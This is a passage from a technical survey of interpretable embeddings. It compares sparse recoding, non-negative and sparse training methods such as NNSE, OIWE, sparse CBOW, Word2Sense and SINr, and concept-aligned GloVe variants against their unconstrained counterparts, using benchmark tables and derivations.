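The fourth row uses a formula adapted from keyword search, which gives more weight to features that few passages have. It recovers the extra loss, and at $k = 32$ the codes beat the reconstructed vectors. Park and colleagues tuned the formula on the same queries, but codes scored with it also beat the reconstructed vectors on two other sets of queries. The formula adds information about how common each feature is in the collection, so the gain does not mean that the codes are more faithful to SimLM.

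Reconstruction harms the top of the ranking more than the rest. At $k = 32$, rankings from the original and reconstructed vectors had a rank correlation of about 0.93, but the search score had fallen by a fifth.

People could use the features to understand the embedding. Another language model wrote a short description of each feature. Given the descriptions of a passage's active features, six graduate students picked the right passage out of ten 94% of the time. They also predicted which of two passages SimLM would rank higher for a query, and were right 90% to 94% of the time.

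In *Latent Terms*, Clavié, Lee and colleagues (2026) say that the 2025 codes give substantially worse search results than the original model. Their own codes matched or beat the original scoring of both single-vector search models they tested. However, they recode the vector of each token (a word or part of a word) before the model merges these vectors into one per text. Their codes can therefore draw on information that the finished embedding has lost, so their success doesn't show that a finished embedding can be recoded without loss.

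*Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) also starts from tokens, using the internal vectors of a large language model. Its embeddings are good at finding texts with a given property. For the query "model stuck in repetitive loop", an ordinary embedding returned a text about loops, while the paper's embedding returned one that kept repeating itself. But Jiang and colleagues caution that such embeddings are not optimised for similarity.

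Some methods give up fidelity on purpose. In *Explanations that Transfer*, Bouchacourt and Brison (2026) recoded three text embeddings for medical search and added a training term that draws the codes of questions towards those of relevant documents. For Google's Gemini embeddings with 256 active features, the search score rose from 52.8 to 59.9 out of 100 on the collection used for training but fell by 4.4 to 6.6 points on five other medical collections. With BGE, an open embedding model, the changes on the other collections ranged from a loss of 3.4 points to a gain of 1.3. The improvement comes from the relevance labels, not sparsity, since a dense version trained without the labels did no better than the original embeddings.

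Because this system ranks documents by the cosine between codes, each feature's contribution to a result can be calculated exactly. For a question about which laboratory tests newborns on retinoids need, the system ranked a passage about acne patients fourth and the passage with the answer twenty-third. Features for laboratories, retinoids and surveillance contributed more to the wrong passage's score, and only the feature for infant health contributed more to the right one's. This explains the new system's mistake, but the original embedding may have ranked the two passages for other reasons.

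Five medical experts read descriptions of features and judged whether each feature would be active in a given passage. Their combined answers were right in 27 of 30 cases. Bouchacourt and Brison drew these features from the 60 that had scored best in automatic tests, so typical features are probably less clear. In those tests, a language model's predictions correlated with actual activity at 0.44 on the training collection and at 0.23 to 0.33 on the others.

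Recoding may be less necessary inside a neural network. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) argued that people can read most neurons directly. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), from Anthropic, found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of sampled cases. However, neurons are internal units, not coordinates of a finished embedding, and the 46% for SimLM's original coordinates suggests that embeddings still need some transformation before people can read them.

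## What happens when sparsity or non-negativity is required during training?

Sparse recoding starts from finished vectors, so we can measure what it loses by comparing its output with them. When an algorithm learns sparse or non-negative vectors directly from a corpus, the closest substitute for an original is a model trained the same way without the constraint. Few methods have a counterpart that differs only in the constraint, because most also change something else, such as the learning rates, the similarity measure or the whole algorithm.

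### Why these constraints pick out axes

Rotating all the word and context vectors together doesn't change the skip-gram or GloVe objective, so the axes of an ordinary embedding are arbitrary. Rotation does change an L1 penalty, which adds up the absolute values of a vector's entries. For example, rotating $(1, 0)$ by 45° gives $(0.71, 0.71)$, which has the same length, but the sum rises from 1 to 1.41. For a vector of length 1 in 300 dimensions, the sum ranges from 1, when the vector lies along an axis, to 17.3, when all entries are equally large. The penalty therefore favours axes on which words have few sizeable values. Reordering the axes and flipping their signs are the only changes of axes that leave the penalty the same for every possible vector.

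Whether vectors satisfy a ban on negative values also depends on the axes. None of the three words in the earlier example, $a = (1, 0)$, $b = (0.8, 0.6)$ and $c = (0, 1)$, has a negative coordinate, but every rotation gives one to $a$ or $c$. Only swapping the two axes avoids this. The constraint is weaker if no words lie near the axes. If the vocabulary contained only $b$ and its close neighbours, a small rotation in either direction would keep every coordinate positive, so the axes would still be partly arbitrary.

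### What non-negativity costs

If no coordinate of $u$ or $v$ is negative, then neither is any of the products that make up their dot product:

$$u\cdot v = \sum_k u_kv_k \ge 0$$

Two vectors with no negative entries can't have a negative cosine. If two words in the original space have a cosine of −0.3, any non-negative embedding will be off by at least 0.3 for that pair, however many dimensions it has. Subtracting the average vector from every word's vector guarantees that some pairs have negative cosines. The resulting vectors add up to zero, so the dot products of all pairs, including each word with itself, also add up to zero. A word's dot product with itself is positive, so some of the others must be negative.

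Even a space without negative cosines may have no exact non-negative version. For example, five vectors of length 1 can be arranged in three dimensions like the ribs of a half-open umbrella, so that each is perpendicular to two of the others and has a cosine of 0.62 with the remaining two. In a non-negative embedding, perpendicular vectors can't both have a non-zero value on the same dimension. Any three of the five vectors include a perpendicular pair, so at most two can share a dimension. Each vector therefore has to divide its squared length of 1 between the two vectors it isn't perpendicular to, which limits the average cosine of the five non-perpendicular pairs to 0.5, below the original 0.62.

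Although non-negative vectors cannot reproduce negative cosines, they can in principle keep the order of all the similarities. Suppose there are $n$ words and every pair gets its own dimension. If the pair's original cosine is $c$, both words get the value $\sqrt{(1+c)/(2n)}$ in that dimension and all other words get zero. One more dimension per word brings its length up to 1. Each new cosine is $(1+c)/(2n)$, which rises with $c$, so every word keeps its nearest neighbours and Spearman scores on similarity benchmarks stay the same. This construction is impractical because a real vocabulary would need billions of dimensions.

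### Factorising co-occurrence statistics

Brian Murphy, Partha Talukdar and Tom Mitchell introduced non-negative sparse embedding (NNSE) in 2012, and most later methods refer back to it. It starts from a table $X$ with one row of corpus statistics per word, for example how strongly the word is associated with each other word. Fyshe, Talukdar and colleagues (2014), in *Interpretable Semantic Vectors from a Joint Model of Brain- and Text-Based Meaning*, write the objective as

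$$\min_{A,D}\; \sum_{i}\lVert X_i - A_iD\rVert^2 + \lambda\lVert A\rVert_1 \quad\text{with } A \ge 0 \text{ and every row of } D \text{ no longer than } 1$$

The rows of $A$ are the word vectors. The formula is nearly the same as for sparse recoding, except that it uses corpus statistics instead of finished vectors and does not allow negative codes. In the dimensions where *chair* has its highest values, the top words are *chairs, seating, couches*, then *mattress, futon, mattresses*, then *supervisor, coordinator, advisor*, so these dimensions cover both the furniture and the person in charge.

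Prouteau, Dugué and Guillot (2024), in *From Communities to Interpretable Network and Word Embedding*, trace three common features of interpretable embeddings to NNSE. The embeddings have many dimensions, because a few can't cover all the themes of a large vocabulary. They are sparse, because each theme concerns only some words. They are also non-negative, because storing the properties a word lacks would be inefficient, apparently for people as well as computers.

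*Sparse Word Embeddings Using l1 Regularized Online Learning* (Sun, Guo and colleagues, 2016) provides the closest thing to a before-and-after comparison for NNSE. The input was a table of positive pointwise mutual information (PPMI), the logarithm of how much more often two words occur together than chance would predict, with negative values set to zero. NNSE reduced the table's 40,000 columns to 300 dimensions, about 33 of them nonzero for the average word. The WordSim-353 correlation rose from 0.62 to 0.69 and the SimLex-999 correlation from 0.24 to 0.28, but analogy accuracy fell from 53% to 29%. That drop can't be attributed to the constraints alone, because NNSE also reduced the number of dimensions, and to fewer than the 1,000 that Murphy and colleagues had used.

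Training with a sparsity penalty can be hard to distinguish from sparse recoding. Fyshe and colleagues ran NNSE on statistics that singular value decomposition had already compressed to 2,000 columns, which amounts to recoding a large dense embedding. They also found that the penalty can be too strong. At Murphy's setting of $\lambda$, four of their 60 test words got all-zero vectors, for which cosine similarity is undefined, so they halved $\lambda$.

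Their own method, joint non-negative sparse embedding (JNNSE), adds a second source of data. Eighteen people looked at 60 nouns with line drawings while a scanner recorded their brain activity, nine with fMRI, which measures blood oxygen, and nine with MEG, which measures magnetic fields. For these nouns, the same row $A_i$ now has to reproduce both the corpus statistics and one person's brain recording $Y_i$:

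$$\sum_{i=1}^{w}\lVert X_i - A_iD^{(c)}\rVert^2 + \sum_{i=1}^{60}\lVert Y_i - A_iD^{(b)}\rVert^2 + \lambda\lVert A\rVert_1$$

The other 17,000 or so nouns have no brain recordings, but their vectors change too, because all the nouns share the dictionary $D^{(c)}$. Fitting the 60 rows to the brain data changes $D^{(c)}$, which changes the remaining rows.

Fyshe and colleagues collected ratings of the 60 nouns on 218 questions, such as whether the thing is alive or can bend. Distances between JNNSE vectors matched distances between these ratings better than distances between text-only NNSE vectors did. In a second test, a program had to match two unseen words to two brain recordings from people whose data was not used in training. JNNSE beat the best text-only version by 6% on average, against a chance level of 50%. In the most telling run, only 30 of the nouns had brain data. JNNSE was still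 7% ahead on the other 30, so the recordings had improved vectors they did not directly constrain. JNNSE is meant to differ from its text-only counterpart, so the difference is not a loss.

Readable dimensions also helped to interpret the brain data. A dimension's row of $D^{(b)}$ shows where in the brain it is active, and the dimension whose top words were *ankle, elbow, knee* was active in areas that earlier studies had linked to body parts. However, the vectors were not very sparse. In the 1,000-dimensional version, every dimension was non-zero for more than about a quarter of the words, so an average word had over 250 non-zero values.

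### Adding a constraint to word2vec

NNSE needs the whole table of statistics in memory, so Sun and colleagues had to restrict it to the 40,000 most frequent words. Word2vec reads the corpus a few words at a time and handled all 388,723. Two groups therefore built the constraints into word2vec.

*Online Learning of Interpretable Word Embeddings* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2015) presents OIWE, a method that trains skip-gram vectors and replaces each negative entry with zero after every step. If many entries turn negative at once, this can move a word's vector far from where the step put it. An improved version first counts the positive entries that the step would make negative. If there are five or more among the 300, it shrinks the step by 40% and counts again, repeating until there are fewer than five or the step is tiny.

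Luo and colleagues trained on text8, a small extract of Wikipedia. The first three rows are correlations with human ratings, multiplied by 100. WS-203 consists of the WordSim-353 pairs that measure similarity rather than relatedness.

| Test | Skip-gram | OIWE, simple clipping | OIWE, smaller steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| WS-203 | 67.4 | 63.7 | 71.7 |
| RG-65 | 50.5 | 56.9 | 57.2 |
| MEN | 52.6 | 57.6 | 56.7 |
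| Word intrusion, % correct | 32.6 | 61.4 | 94.8 |

The gain in readability is very large, although the paper doesn't report how many judges or questions it is based on. The two OIWE columns differ only in step size, so how a method enforces non-negativity seems to matter as much as the constraint itself.

The similarity gains are less certain. *Interpretable Word Embeddings*, the code page for the method, gives nearly equal scores on the full WordSim-353: 0.642 for OIWE and 0.638 for skip-gram. On MEN, OIWE scored 68.7 with 400 dimensions and 56.7 with 300, a bigger gap than the one between OIWE and skip-gram. Unlike skip-gram, OIWE also gives each word its own learning rate and uses the same vector for a word whether it is the current word or a neighbour, so skip-gram is not a true unconstrained counterpart.

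The single vector has a side effect that Luo and colleagues do not discuss. Skip-gram uses $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$ to turn the dot product of two words into the probability that they are true neighbours and not a random pair. With non-negative vectors on both sides, the dot product is at least 0 and the probability at least 0.5, so the model can never predict that two words are unlikely neighbours. The lowest score it can give a random pair is a dot product of exactly 0, which means that the words share no dimension. Pushing random pairs towards 0 probably helps to make the dimensions distinct, but it also treats unrelated words the same as words that occur together less often than chance. NNSE avoids this restriction because its dictionary may contain negative values.

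Sun and colleagues chose sparsity without a ban on negative values. They worked with CBOW, the word2vec variant that predicts a word from the average of its neighbours' vectors, and subtracted an L1 penalty on the word vectors from the quantity that training maximises:

$$L_{\text{sparse}} = L_{\text{CBOW}} - \lambda\sum_{w}\lVert w\rVert_1$$

Ordinary training would produce hardly any zeros from this formula. Each step relies on a few words of text, so its direction is noisy, and if an entry reaches zero, the next step moves it away. Sun and colleagues instead used regularised dual averaging, which keeps a running average of all the gradients an entry has received. If the average is within a threshold of zero, the entry becomes exactly zero. Otherwise it is proportional to the amount by which the average exceeds the threshold. With a threshold of 0.005, an average of 0.003 gives zero, while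 0.012 gives a value proportional to 0.007.

This rule contributes more to the zeros than the objective does. Sparse recoding and NNSE both limit the norms of the dictionary vectors, so training can't reduce the penalty just by shrinking every code. Sparse CBOW doesn't limit the norms of its context vectors.

Sun and colleagues offer the most controlled comparison of constrained and unconstrained training, because they trained both versions on the same billion words of Wikipedia, with the same number of dimensions and settings. They also applied the sparse coding method of Faruqui and colleagues to the already trained CBOW vectors.

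| | CBOW | Sparse CBOW | Sparse coding, 300 dimensions | Sparse coding, 3,000 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-zero entries per word | 300 | 30 | 35 | 125 |
| Semantic analogies | 79.4% | 73.2% | 29.0% | 74.7% |
| Syntactic analogies | 68.8% | 67.5% | 28.4% | 61.2% |
| WordSim-353 | 0.672 | 0.683 | 0.599 | 0.682 |
| SimLex-999 | 0.388 | 0.445 | 0.304 | 0.391 |
| Rare words | 0.452 | 0.423 | 0.388 | 0.448 |
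| Distance ratio | 1.09 | 1.39 | 1.24 | – |

Sparse CBOW answered nearly 700 fewer analogies correctly than CBOW, a drop of 3.5 percentage points overall. That drop is over three times the range across Rettenmeier's fastText runs, so retraining alone is unlikely to explain it. With fewer than 85% zeros, sparse CBOW did about as well as CBOW. The score on SimLex-999 rose by almost six points. The gain on WordSim-353 is weaker evidence, because Sun and colleagues had used part of that list to choose $\lambda$.

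CBOW averages 56.2 over the four tests and sparse CBOW averages 56.3, which Sun and colleagues take as a sign that sparsity does not harm performance. But sparse CBOW scores higher on some tests and lower on others, and both the gains and the losses are departures from CBOW.

Sparse CBOW also scores better on the distance ratio, which this paper introduced, although ratios from different spaces are not strictly comparable. The top words in each dimension are more convincing evidence. The list for one sparse dimension begins *hugely, enormously, immensely, wildly, tremendously*, while the list for one ordinary CBOW dimension begins *beat, finish, wedding, prize, read*.

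### Dimensions that start as groups of words

Two other methods have no need for a penalty or for clipping, because their vectors hold probabilities or shares, which can't be negative.

*Word2Sense* (Panigrahi, Simhadri and Bhattacharyya, 2019) uses latent Dirichlet allocation, a standard topic model. It treats each word as a document made up of all the words found within five places of it in the corpus. The model represents each document as a mixture of topics, here called senses, and each sense is a list of probabilities over the vocabulary. Panigrahi and colleagues extracted 3,000 senses from about 3.5 billion words of text and merged the most similar ones, which left 2,250. A word's vector combines the senses in its own document with those in which the word tends to appear as a neighbour. The method keeps the 75 largest values and scales them to add up to 1.

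The top words for the three strongest senses of *tie* relate to knots and ropes, shirts and jackets, and football scores, respectively. In a word intrusion test on 300 randomly chosen senses, a majority of the three judges found the intruder 75% of the time.

Word2Sense has no unconstrained counterpart, since the constraints are part of the model. The paper compares it with 500-dimensional skip-gram vectors, which score slightly higher on most similarity lists (0.393 against 0.388 on SimLex-999, 0.780 against 0.772 on MEN) and slightly lower on rare words. The scores also use different similarity measures, cosine for skip-gram and Jensen–Shannon divergence for Word2Sense. The divergence is 0 for two identical sets of probabilities and largest for two words with no sense in common.

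Sparsity did reduce performance in one experiment, which tested whether one word implies another, as *dog* implies *animal*. Average precision was 0.751 with 75 senses and 0.791 when Panigrahi and colleagues skipped that cut and kept all the senses. However, readable senses make it possible to restrict a word to those that fit a particular sentence, which a dense vector doesn't allow. On a test of similarity in context, this raised the correlation from 0.644 to as much as 0.670.

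SINr, which Prouteau and colleagues first published in 2021, starts from a network in which each word is a node and the link between two words is weighted by the number of times they occur together. The Louvain method, a standard algorithm, divides the network into communities of closely linked words, and each community becomes a dimension. A word's value in a dimension is roughly the share of its links that lead into that community. If *coffee* had 40 of its 50 links in a community about drinks and 10 in one about farming, its vector would have 0.8 and 0.2 in those two dimensions and zeros elsewhere.

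Guillot, Prouteau and Dugué (2023), in *Sparser is better*, trained SINr on the 100-million-word British National Corpus, which produced vectors with 8,454 dimensions. The top words in the three strongest dimensions for *mint* are *tbsp, oregano, diced*; *Gibson, gigged, charvel*; and *minted, minting, hoards*. The second dimension is about guitars, presumably because sellers describe them as in mint condition. In skip-gram vectors trained on the same corpus, *mint*, *insulin* and *oxygen* all had the same strongest dimension, whose top words were *scalar, tablespoon, vesicular, dystrophy*. Skip-gram did better on word similarity, with correlations of 0.72 on MEN and 0.65 on WordSim-353, compared with 0.66 and 0.62 for SINr.

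A vector with hundreds of non-zero values is hard to read even if every dimension is clear. Psychological studies suggest that people describe a thing with about ten features, so Guillot and colleagues kept only the strongest values of each word and set the rest to zero. Similarity scores held steady with as few as 50 values per word, and SINr's improved somewhat. With ten values, scores fell for all the models they tested, most of all for skip-gram. SINr's dimensions are communities of words, and Béranger, Dugué and colleagues (2023) point out that many of these dimensions are active for only a few words, while a few are active for a large number. In *Filtering communities in word co-occurrence networks to foster the emergence of meaning*, they study whether filtering the communities improves the embedding.

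### Is it better to build sparsity in from the start?

Trifonov, Ganea and colleagues (2018), in *Learning and Evaluating Sparse Interpretable Sentence Embeddings*, give the clearest argument for requiring sparsity during training. The constraint builds in the assumption that each word combines a few separate features. Without it, training may mix the features in ways that a later step can't easily undo. Sun and colleagues add that a separate coding step loses information. In principle, training from the corpus can also capture information that a 300-dimensional embedding has discarded and that no recoding of that embedding could restore.

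Trifonov and colleagues tested the argument on sentences instead of words, using a neural network that compresses a sentence and then reconstructs it. In one version, they trained the network normally and recoded its vectors afterwards. In two others, the network used sparse vectors throughout training. One of these kept only the largest values, and the other applied Sparsemax, a function that turns a vector into probabilities, many of them zero. The table shows how similar in wording the ten highest-ranking sentences of a dimension are, on a scale from 0 to 1.

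| | Photo captions | Film dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| Random pairs of sentences | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| Dense vectors | 0.14 | 0.31 |
| Recoded afterwards, 15 values per sentence | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| Trained with the 15 largest values | 0.18 | 0.33 |
| Trained with Sparsemax | 0.06–0.07 | 0.19–0.22 |

Keeping the 15 largest values during training was about as good as recoding for captions and slightly better for dialogue. Sparsemax did worse than dense vectors on both, and on captions its top sentences had less in common than random pairs. These results give the argument little support, at least for sentences.

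The comparison by Sun and colleagues looks stronger, since at 300 dimensions sparse CBOW answered 70% of all analogies correctly and sparse coding only 29%. But sparse coding needs many more dimensions than the dense vectors to work well, and at 3,000 it came within three points of sparse CBOW. It also scored higher on rare words. Training with the penalty leaves a quarter as many non-zero values per word, but this compactness is a narrower advantage than avoiding a loss of information. The comparison also uses the cosines between the sparse codes. The vectors reconstructed from those codes might have done better, since Templeton found them much more accurate on analogies.

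Prouteau and colleagues argue that a post-hoc explanation needs a second model to explain the first, which takes more resources and leaves the first as opaque as before. This objection applies to tools that explain a classifier's decisions, but not really to a rotated or recoded embedding, which people can read directly once it has replaced the original.

Stability is a more practical advantage, though there is good evidence of it only for SINr. Over ten runs on the British National Corpus, the standard deviation of SINr's MEN score was 0.0006, compared with 0.002 for skip-gram. SINr is therefore not strictly deterministic, and Guillot and colleagues consider even this small variation a flaw. Similar scores don't guarantee that each run finds the same communities, and therefore the same dimensions.

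However, these methods all need the corpus, so someone who has only a published set of vectors can't use them, and someone who has built a search tool on existing vectors would have to replace them all. The new vectors may also capture different relations between words. SINr's communities group words that occur side by side, such as *tbsp* and *oregano*, whereas skip-gram gives similar vectors to words that occur in similar surroundings, such as two herbs, whether or not they ever appear together. Sparse CBOW keeps the original prediction task, but its scores on SimLex-999 and the analogies still move in opposite directions. Neither Sun and colleagues nor Luo and colleagues counted how many nearest neighbours their vectors share with the unconstrained ones, so it is unknown how much the constraint changes which words are close together, even when the prediction task stays the same.

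## Can training assign a named concept to each dimension without changing the rest?

Sparsity and non-negativity make dimensions readable, but the corpus determines what each dimension represents. In concept-aligned GloVe, a 2018 method, people choose the concepts in advance, and training penalises the words listed under each concept for low values on its dimension. Şenel and colleagues report that the semantic structure of the original embedding survives, but they base this on benchmark scores.

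### The added cost

*Roget's Thesaurus* arranges English words in a tree, from a few broad classes down to narrow categories. Şenel and colleagues started at the root and split every branch with more than 452 different words into its sub-branches. They dropped the smallest groups and those with the rarest words, which left 300 groups, one for each dimension. The groups contain 16,242 words, about 6% of the vocabulary, and each of these words belongs to two groups on average. Some groups include words only loosely related to their names. The group for *arrival* includes *airport*, *return* and *port*, but also *light*, *hit* and *complete*.

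The new objective is

$$J = \sum_{i,j} f(X_{ij})\Big[\big(w_i^{T}\tilde{w}_j + b_i + \tilde{b}_j - \log X_{ij}\big)^2 + k\Big(\sum_{l:\,i\in F_l} g(w_{i,l}) + \sum_{l:\,j\in F_l} g(\tilde{w}_{j,l})\Big)\Big]$$

The squared term is ordinary GloVe. $F_l$ is the word group for dimension $l$, and $w_{i,l}$ is the value of word $i$ on that dimension. The function $g$ turns this value into a cost:

$$g(x) = \begin{cases}\tfrac{1}{2}e^{-2x} & \text{if } x < 0.5\\[2pt] \dfrac{1}{4e\,x} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

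A listed word receives a penalty of 0.5 if its value on its concept's dimension is 0, 0.18 if the value is 0.5, and 0.09 if it is 1. A small increase in value reduces the penalty about eleven times as much at 0 as at 1, so training pushes low values up more strongly than high ones. When Şenel and colleagues tried $e^{-x}$, which falls more slowly, training did not converge properly.

The weight $k$ controls how strongly the method penalizes a low value relative to GloVe's own errors. At $k = 0$ the method is plain GloVe, and the main experiments use $k = 0.1$.

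### How unlisted words follow

The added cost applies only to listed words, but GloVe's own term passes its effect on. If the dot product of word $i$ and context word $j$ is too small for how often they occur together, a training step changes $w_i$ by an amount proportional to

$$f(X_{ij})\big(\log X_{ij} - b_i - \tilde{b}_j - w_i^{T}\tilde{w}_j\big)\,\tilde{w}_j$$

The word's vector moves in the direction of the context vector $\tilde{w}_j$, so it rises most on the dimensions where the context vector is high. *Award* is in the group for *judgment*, and the term added to the objective has raised its context vector on that dimension. *Academy* is not in the group, but it often occurs next to *award*, so each such step also raises *academy* on the judgment dimension. The context vector of *academy* rises there too, and can then raise the vectors of other words.

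The top words on the warfare dimension show this effect. They include *army*, *soldiers*, *troops*, *mujahideen* and *Luftwaffe*, none of which is in the thesaurus group.

### Comparison with plain GloVe

Şenel and colleagues trained GloVe with and without the constraint on the same 1.1 billion words of English Wikipedia, using the same settings, so the two versions differ only in the constraint. The SEMCAT scores use a minimum group size of five.

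| Test | Plain GloVe | Concept-aligned GloVe |
|---|---|---|
| Word intrusion, five people | 28% | 71% |
| SEMCAT score | 29.2 | 65.2 |
| Word similarity, 13 lists | 0.552 | 0.579 |
| Semantic analogies | 78.94% | 79.96% |
| Syntactic analogies | 64.12% | 63.52% |
| All analogies | 70.99% | 71.15% |

The intrusion test is the strongest evidence of readability. Each person answered 600 questions in random order, one for every dimension of both embeddings. Guessing would get 20% right. People found 57% to 81% of the intruders in the aligned version, and even the person who improved least found almost twice as many as in plain GloVe. The SEMCAT score is weaker evidence, because projecting finished vectors onto category averages scored 65.0 but badly distorted the similarities between words.

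The overall analogy gain of 0.16 points is too small to distinguish from random variation. In Rettenmeier's 128 word2vec runs, English analogy scores had a standard deviation of 0.20 points, so two ordinary runs typically differ by more than the gain. The small loss on syntactic analogies is more likely to be real, because Şenel and colleagues repeated the comparison with 200 and 400 dimensions and found a loss of about 0.6 points every time.

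The aligned version scored 78.3% on sentiment classification. The paper gives two scores for plain GloVe, so the gain is either almost six points or only one, depending on which score is right.

Şenel and colleagues also varied $k$ from 0.02 to 0.4. Readability rose quickly at first, then more slowly beyond 0.1, and stopped rising at about 0.3. The SEMCAT score depends only on how words rank on a dimension, and once the listed words are at the top, pushing them higher doesn't change their rank. As $k$ grew, syntactic analogies got worse, semantic analogies hardly changed and average similarity rose slowly. Raising $k$ well above 0.1 therefore makes syntactic analogies worse with little or no gain in readability.

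### Words with several senses

Some dimensions fail to isolate their concept. The top words for *taste* include *artistic*, *elegance* and *connoisseur*, but also *Kraków*, *Katarzyna* and *Warsaw*. The thesaurus lists *polish* in the sense of refinement, but the training text is in lower case, so *polish* and *Polish* share a vector and Polish names also score high on the dimension. *Przeworsk*, *Cucuteni* and *Plaquemine*, also near the top, are names of archaeological cultures, so the word *culture* probably causes a similar problem. The dimension for *redundancy* has words related to *excess* and *surplus*, such as *extra* and *bonus*, but also *drug*, presumably because of *overdose*.

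Şenel and colleagues searched for bad examples and consider most dimensions as clear as the one for warfare. They suggest that words with fewer ties to other concepts, such as *Warsaw*, are more easily pulled toward a wrong one. Both the errors and the successes arise because GloVe's term in the training objective keeps words that occur together close to each other, whether or not they share the sense in the thesaurus.

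### Has the rest of the space stayed the same?

Şenel and colleagues argue that the method leaves the original learning mechanism mostly unaffected, because the term added to the training objective directly changes only 33,319 of about 90 million numbers in the word vectors, less than 0.05%. But that count excludes indirect changes. *Army* and *mujahideen* also rose on the warfare dimension, though neither was on its word list. This spread to unlisted words makes the method useful, but it is also evidence that much more of the embedding has changed than those 33,319 numbers.

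The analogy results fit this. The aligned version answered about 90 more semantic questions correctly than plain GloVe. Only about five of these were among the 1,635 questions that contain a listed word, and the other 85 were among questions without one. Some of the difference may be ordinary variation between runs, but the results don't suggest that the changes are confined to listed words. Şenel and colleagues instead emphasise the gain on questions made up entirely of listed words, from 77.3% to 83.6%, which is seven more correct answers out of only 110.

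The higher similarity scores also count against the claim that nothing else changed. The correlation with human ratings rose on 12 of 13 lists, which is useful, but it means the order of the pairs must differ from that in the original space. The average also rose at all three vector sizes and grew with $k$, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

The cosines can change even when the formula keeps GloVe's cost. Carrington and colleagues showed that invertible linear maps can change the cosines without changing that cost, so the added term can lead training to a solution with different cosines. *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (2026) makes the same point about neural representations in general and recommends comparing them by quantities that such maps do not affect.

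The adjustable numbers $b$ allow yet another change. Add the same vector $c$ to every word vector and subtract $c^{T}\tilde{w}_j$ from each $\tilde{b}_j$:

$$(w_i + c)^{T}\tilde{w}_j + b_i + \big(\tilde{b}_j - c^{T}\tilde{w}_j\big) = w_i^{T}\tilde{w}_j + b_i + \tilde{b}_j$$

GloVe's cost stays the same. If every coordinate of $c$ is positive, the added cost falls, because all listed words now have higher values. But the top words of each dimension don't change, so the embedding is no more readable, and the cosines do change. For example, the vectors $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ have a cosine of 0, which becomes 0.8 after adding $(1, 1)$ to both. Training does change the top words, so it does more than shift the whole vocabulary. But the formula alone doesn't guarantee that the dimensions will be readable or that the original cosines will be preserved.

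A direct test would compare each word's nearest neighbours in the two versions, but Şenel and colleagues don't report this overlap, or the overlap between two runs of plain GloVe. Wendlandt and colleagues found that ten neighbours work about as well as 100 for measuring stability. But when Rettenmeier ranked words by how stable their GloVe neighbours were, the rankings for ten and 50 neighbours had a correlation of only 0.77, so testing several list lengths would be safer. So far, the evidence supports only the narrower claim that concept alignment keeps GloVe's benchmark performance with a small loss in grammar.

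### A concept at each end

The 2018 method uses only the positive end of each dimension. Şenel, Şahinuç and colleagues (2022), in *Learning interpretable word embeddings via bidirectional alignment of dimensions with semantic concepts*, extended it to both ends and called the result BiImp. It pushes the words of one concept up and those of another down, so 300 dimensions can hold 600 concepts. (The printed formula rewards ever lower values at the negative end without limit, which is probably a mistake. A mirrored version of $g$ would give the intended push.)

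The two concepts can be opposites, such as *good* and *bad*, or unrelated. Şenel and colleagues paired groups at random and required only that paired groups share no words. If food is at one end of a dimension and warfare at the other, a word for army rations is pushed toward both and may end up near zero, like a word related to neither. Words for food and words for war also get opposite signs, which lowers their dot products without any basis in the corpus.

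BiImp modifies skip-gram instead of GloVe. Şenel and colleagues trained it on 2.1 billion words of Wikipedia and used SEMCAT to score the two ends of each dimension separately. The next table shows how the results depend on the weight of the added loss term. The BiImp columns are for a version that reserves one dimension for gender and assigns the other 299 to concepts from WordNet. This version performs much like BiImp without the gender dimension.

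| Test | Skip-gram | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.2 | Weight 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEMCAT, positive end | 12.8 | 36.9 | 41.2 | 54.3 |
| SEMCAT, negative end | 12.9 | 38.5 | 44.8 | 58.5 |
| Word similarity, 13 lists | 0.607 | 0.606 | 0.591 | 0.489 |
| Semantic analogies | 79.9% | 79.1% | 78.1% | 73.3% |
| Syntactic analogies | 67.6% | 66.6% | 65.2% | 45.6% |
| Film review sentiment | 80.3% | 80.4% | 79.6% | 79.8% |

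At a weight of 0.1, both ends of each dimension are about three times as readable as in skip-gram, and benchmark scores barely change. Readability is highest at a weight of 1, but the similarity score falls by 0.118 and the syntactic analogy score by 22 points. The cosines must be very different at this weight, but sentiment accuracy hardly changes because a classifier can adjust to new coordinates.

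The paper's claim that BiImp improves readability without sacrificing performance therefore holds only for low weights. Its main benchmark table averages over weights from 0.025 to 0.2, while its readability table goes up to 1, so the best scores in the two tables belong to different embeddings. Scores on word-similarity tests also fall as the weight rises, whereas they rose with $k$ in the 2018 experiments, so the earlier gain is not a general benefit of assigning concepts to dimensions.

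Concepts from *Roget's Thesaurus* gave more readable dimensions than concepts from WordNet, but did much more harm to similarity and analogies. Both differences may arise because the 600 Roget groups have about 40,000 entries in total and the 600 WordNet groups about 19,000, so training with Roget pushes more than twice as many values.

### Confining one attribute to one dimension

If a concept has its own dimension, it should be possible to delete the concept by deleting the dimension. Zhao, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Gender-Neutral Word Embeddings*, tried this with gender. Their gender-neutral GloVe splits each word vector into one reserved coordinate $w^{(g)}$ and the remaining coordinates $w^{(a)}$, and adds two costs to the ordinary GloVe cost $J_G$:

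$$J = J_G \;-\; 0.8\,\Big|\sum_{\text{male}} w^{(g)} - \sum_{\text{female}} w^{(g)}\Big| \;+\; 0.8\sum_{\text{neutral}}\big(v_g^{T}w^{(a)}\big)^2$$

The first addition uses the reserved coordinate to separate words that are male by definition, such as *waiter*, from those that are female by definition, such as *waitress*. The second discourages neutral words, such as *doctor*, from leaning towards either gender on the other coordinates. The vector $v_g$ is the average difference between male and female words on those other coordinates, and the program recalculates it before each pass through the data. All values must stay between −1 and 1, because the first addition would otherwise reward an ever larger gap.

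Zhao and colleagues measured how far occupation words lean along the line between *he* and *she*. The average was 0.080 in plain GloVe and 0.052 in gender-neutral GloVe. They also used each embedding to pick, from four word pairs, the one most like *he* and *she*. Gender-neutral GloVe gave the pair whose words differ in gender by definition 97.7% of the time, and plain GloVe 80.2%. However, training had used most of these pairs. On the 40 questions with unused pairs, the scores were 75% and 57.5%.

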